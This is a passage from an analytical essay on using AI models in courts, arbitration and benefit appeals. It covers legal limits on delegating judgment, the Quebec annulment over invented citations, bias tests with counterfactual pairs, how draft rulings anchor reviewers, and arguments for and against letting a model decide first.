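|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | Tentative rulings | Usually the model | Whether citations match their sources | None reported |
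| Shenzhen courts | Reasons for the judge's decision | The judge | Number of cases, judges' feedback | None reported |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | A complete draft award | The model | Time, cost, expert feedback | None reported |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | A recommended decision | The model | Wrong law, missed documents | None reported |
| JudgeGPT, Pakistan | Answers and draft text | Depends on the prompt | Caseload, appeals, writing, biased language | None reported |
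| Default judgment assistant | An answer on each requirement | The model | Accuracy and time | None reported |

### What the law allows

Courts that have addressed the question generally say a model may help a judge but not replace one. Pakistan's Supreme Court took this position in April 2025, according to the Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025). China's Supreme People's Court takes the same position in its guidance and says it applies however far the technology advances.

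*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes similar advice from a committee of the New York courts, which says that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should check the output independently. The courts' technology division also controls which tools judges can use, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. An approved tool could still change its draft ruling when a clerk reverses the order of the arguments. More than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who answered a recent survey already use at least one AI tool.

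Drafting is hard to separate from judgment in practice, because whoever drafts the decision in Reyes's case has to choose which facts to mention and which argument to answer at length. A judge who approves the draft may never consider a version that leaves out Reyes's mother's fall, or one that begins with it.

The Quebec Superior Court enforced the limit in April 2026, when it annulled an arbitrator's award. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited three court cases, an article and an earlier award that did not exist, as well as a labour tribunal decision that did not support the point it was cited for. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI invented every citation, which does not fit Gowling WLG's account of the labour tribunal decision. The court concluded that the arbitrator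 had improperly handed part of the decision over to AI. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* notes that the court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) reads the ruling as a guide for judges' decisions as well.

In that case, the invented authorities were the evidence that the arbitrator had delegated judgment. A tool that cites only real cases would leave no such evidence, even if the arbitrator had signed its draft without reading it. The ban on delegating judgment will be hard to enforce unless the system records the model's output and the human's changes to it.

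The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool as well as its use. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar systems in alternative dispute resolution and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, taking into account the risk that those people will rely on it too readily. The Act does not require tests with counterfactual pairs, though they would be an obvious way to look for bias. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027.

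### Hearing both sides and giving reasons

Courts and agencies that use a model must still give each party a fair chance to answer the case against it. Many must also give the losing party reasons for the decision.

A model can undermine the right to be heard by leaving a party's argument out of a summary. Learned Hand can condense hundreds of pages, and a judge who relies on its summary will not consider what it omits. The AAA guards against this well by having the parties check the model's summary of their submissions before the case goes further.

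A model's draft can also include a point that nobody raised, such as that Reyes's brother could have gone to help their mother. A fair judge who thought of this would ask Reyes about it before ruling against her. The AAA's parties do not see the draft award, so they cannot answer a new point in it unless the human arbitrator asks them. If a court shows the parties a tentative ruling before a hearing, they can respond to it.

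Parties also need to know that a model was involved, because otherwise they cannot ask for the prompt or for a second run with the arguments in reverse order. Los Angeles judges do not have to disclose that they used Learned Hand, and the state's rules only require them to consider disclosing it.

Having to write reasons can also change the decision. A judge who cannot convincingly justify a first impression may decide the other way. In Shenzhen, the model does most of this writing. Liu worries that a well-organised argument for the judge's first impression could reinforce a mistake or a prejudice. He and his co-researchers call this the "echo of bias", and he says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it.

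Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment lends his worry some support. A legal expert found no unsound analysis among a model's opposite answers. If the judge's first impression favours the council, the model can probably write good reasons for that, but it could have written equally good ones for Reyes. The judge therefore could not spot a mistake from the quality of the draft.

### How a draft affects the person who reviews it

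If a model suggests a ruling before the judge has decided, the judge may follow it. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, thinks AI could save time on repetitive motions but calls its use to generate rulings "problematic". He believes even a clerk's suggested ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot made the same point to the Los Angeles Times, adding that a draft can become a reference point even for someone who rejects it.

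The court replies, fairly, that clerks and research attorneys have long helped judges with analysis and drafting. But one model may repeat the same mistake for every judge who uses it, whereas a court's clerks make different mistakes from one another.

Review does not automatically improve a draft. Let $e$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is

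$$e(1-c) + s(1-e).$$

If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer corrects 40% of those but spoils 2% of the right ones, the final error rate is 7.8%. A judge who would have been wrong in 7% of cases without the drafts does slightly worse with them. No one seems to have measured the correction rate $c$ for judges who review a model's rulings. The gains that Worledge and colleagues found show that review can work well when reviewers can check each answer against a quotation.

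Reviewers can catch false citations and misread documents, but they are much less likely to correct an error caused by an irrelevant cue, because they see only one version of the file. If Reyes would have won under the name Clarke, a reviewer could not tell that from a well-argued draft against her, and would overturn the draft only for some other reason. Human review therefore can't replace testing the model on counterfactual pairs.

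Researchers could measure how strongly drafts influence judges by giving the same file to three groups, one with a draft ruling for Reyes, one with a draft for the council and one with no draft. If 65% of the first group and 45% of the second ruled for Reyes, the choice of draft would have changed that share by 20 percentage points. About 100 judges per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of that size.

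A court could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they open the draft. That would protect them from following the model, but they would have to read the file first and would lose some of the time the draft saves. It would also bring back Liu's worry about reinforcing a first impression. Alternatively, the model could set out the best case for each side without naming a winner. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, suggest a similar use, with judges testing their own reasoning against counterarguments from a model.

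### The case for letting the model go first

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that we should in principle accept a program as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is adequately protected against hacking. He thinks we should assess the program by how persuasive its opinions are, even though it produces them without human judgment.

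The best reply to Volokh is that a persuasive opinion can hide an arbitrary result. A model that rules for whichever party comes second may write an excellent opinion for Reyes in one order and for the council in the other. Expert readers who saw only one opinion per case would not notice. But this is an objection to Volokh's test, not to AI judges in general. He could add counterfactual pairs to the competition and still judge programs by their output, and he could insist that human judges take the same test.

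Speed is the most practical argument. Klapper, who once clerked for a federal judge, told the Los Angeles Times that some cases waited almost a year because he could never find five free hours for the motions. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports the AAA's early estimates that its system cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. It adds that the savings could make it worthwhile to arbitrate small claims that are now too expensive to pursue. If Reyes would otherwise wait ten months without her benefit, a fallible decision tomorrow may be better for her, provided that she can quickly get a human to review it if she loses.

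Supporters also argue that models are consistent and are not swayed by sympathy. In the experiments, emotional pleas did not change the models' decisions when a clear rule fixed the answer. On hard legal questions, however, some models changed their decisions when the arguments were reordered, and some gave different prison sentences depending on the defendant's sex. Both arguments are therefore stronger for cases that a fixed rule decides.

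Appeals can leave most of the model's mistakes uncorrected, which weakens the last argument for letting it decide first. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5,000 claimants a year, 20% of them appeal, and the reviewers correct 80% of those refusals. Then 800 people get their money and 4,200 do not. People who are ill, poor or unsure of the language are probably less likely to appeal, so they would bear more than their share of the uncorrected mistakes. Even a claimant who does appeal has little evidence to point to if the model refused her because of her surname.

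Human officials also make mistakes that nobody appeals, so this objection doesn't by itself favour them. A model's mistakes can even be easier to correct. If an agency learns that surnames affect the model's decisions, it can rerun every past refusal under several names and reopen the cases where the result changes, whereas it could not make a human official decide a year's cases again. But the agency has to keep the files and the model version, and somebody has to look for the fault first.

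### One model in every case

The fear that one model's error will repeat across every case is partly about groups and partly about individuals. Suppose each of 100 officials leans for or against claimants from a certain district by 5 percentage points, in directions that vary at random. The average lean across all the officials is typically only about 0.5 points, because

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5.$$

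A single model with a 5-point lean would apply the full lean to everyone from that district, which is ten times worse for the group. An individual claimant still faces a 5-point lean when she meets one official, but she might get a different official the next time she applies, whereas a single model would have the same lean every time.

When a single known model decides cases, parties can also practise on it. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator to give one party a non-binding simulated decision. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind" and to test them in the simulator. Most of this preparation is harmless, since clear headings help human readers too.

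Practice could become a problem if a party tried many versions of a submission and kept the most successful. Suppose the wording typically moves the party's chance of winning by 10 percentage points either way, around an average of 50%. If the party could measure each version's chance exactly and the variation followed a bell curve, the best of 20 versions would win about 69% of the time on average. Identifying the best version would take far more than one simulated decision per version, but a party with a large budget could run more if the service allowed it.

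The AAA could reply that experienced lawyers already tailor arguments to particular judges, and that a simulator is cheaper than a lawyer who knows the judge, so equal access to simulators could help weaker parties. This seems right for two companies in a construction dispute. But a benefit claimant who files one appeal in her life won't rehearse it, while the agency on the other side can learn from thousands of appeals. Keeping the model secret would make rehearsing harder, but it would also prevent claimants from testing it for bias.

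### Whether a model should make the choice at all

The most basic objection would remain even if a model passed every test. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) respond to judges such as Kevin Newsom who ask models for the ordinary meaning of legal words. They argue that someone always has to decide which context matters and what a reasonable reader would think, and that these are value judgments. Using a model shifts these judgments to whoever writes the prompt and the engineers who design the system, where they are harder to see.

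Pruss and Allen's other main argument is that the American constitution gives judges the job of deciding cases. A judge who let a model decide would abandon that job as surely as one who tossed a coin, even if the model perfectly predicted what most people think. They therefore accept that judges will ask a model what "vehicle" ordinarily means and treat the answer as flawed evidence, like a dictionary definition, but they say a model must never decide whether a parent with a baby stroller has broken a ban on vehicles in the park. They also predict "LLM-shopping", in which judges choose the model or wording that supports the result they want.

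Coan and Surden similarly argue that using a model moves choices elsewhere without eliminating them, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". They had 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude decide two real US Supreme Court disputes, on abortion and on race in college admissions. Without instructions on method, both models followed the existing precedents. When told to read the constitution according to its original meaning, both overruled them. Both also consistently changed their answers when given standard counterarguments. Newer models may change their answers less readily, but whoever chooses the method would still determine much of the result.

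Yet Coan and Surden do not conclude that courts should avoid AI. They point out that human judges have biases too, and that judges' real motives can be unclear even to themselves, so the question is which decision-maker does a given task better. This is the best reply to Pruss and Allen's first argument. If an agency writes in its instructions that caring for a parent counts as a good reason, claimants can challenge that choice, whereas a hundred officials might each make the same choice without telling anyone. The reply works only for choices that someone writes down, not for those hidden in a model's training.

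The objection based on authority is harder to answer for courts than for other bodies. A legislature can decide who makes benefit decisions, and the parties to an arbitration can agree on almost anyone. A judge has no similar power to pass a case to someone else. More accurate models would not change this, because the objection does not depend on how often models are wrong.

Posner and Saran raise a different doubt, that a model which decides like a student may lack an experienced judge's sense of when to depart from a rule. A first-instance official often has no authority to depart from a rule, though, so deciding like a student may be what the job requires. That answers the doubt for the 28-day limit on closing a stall, but not for the clause about a reasonable excuse, which requires the official to use judgment.

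### Routine decisions and contested trials

Letting a model decide first is easiest to defend when the question has a checkable answer and the file contains everything needed to find it. Default judgments and many agency decisions about dates, forms and income limits fit this description well. The reviewer can compare the recommendation with the document, and the claimant can see what went wrong.

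In a contested trial, by contrast, the judge may have to decide which of two witnesses to believe, and the rest of the decision depends on the answer. Liu thinks AI cannot yet make such findings of fact, and the AAA considers its system unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex factual disputes. Mistakes about facts are also harder to correct on appeal, because appeal courts concentrate on the law. Even when the facts are undisputed, a hard legal question still raises the problems of argument order and unequal advocates.

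A tool that only drafts may help little with the simplest cases. Liu found that Shenzhen judges who handled small loan disputes had little interest in the system because those cases need little reasoning. To save much time on them, a court would have to let the model decide them as well as write the decisions, which Chinese guidance does not allow.

Somebody also has to decide which cases are routine. Coan and Surden think AI might eventually help with routine constitutional questions, but only with careful oversight and a reliable way to identify which questions are routine. Reyes's benefit appeal looks routine, since the file shows she missed an interview. It stops being routine once she says her mother had a fall that morning, because somebody must then decide whether that was a good reason. If a model sorts the files, its sorting is the first decision. The agency should test that too,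 because a claimant who writes fluently might reach a human official more often than one with the same excuse who writes badly.

An agency could reduce the risk by letting the model approve claims but not refuse them. An official would decide every other case from the file, without seeing a draft. Irrelevant cues could still affect who got a quick approval, and the public would pay for some mistaken approvals. But no claimant would lose because of the model alone. This arrangement does not work for a lawsuit between two builders, because a mistake in favour of one is a loss for the other.
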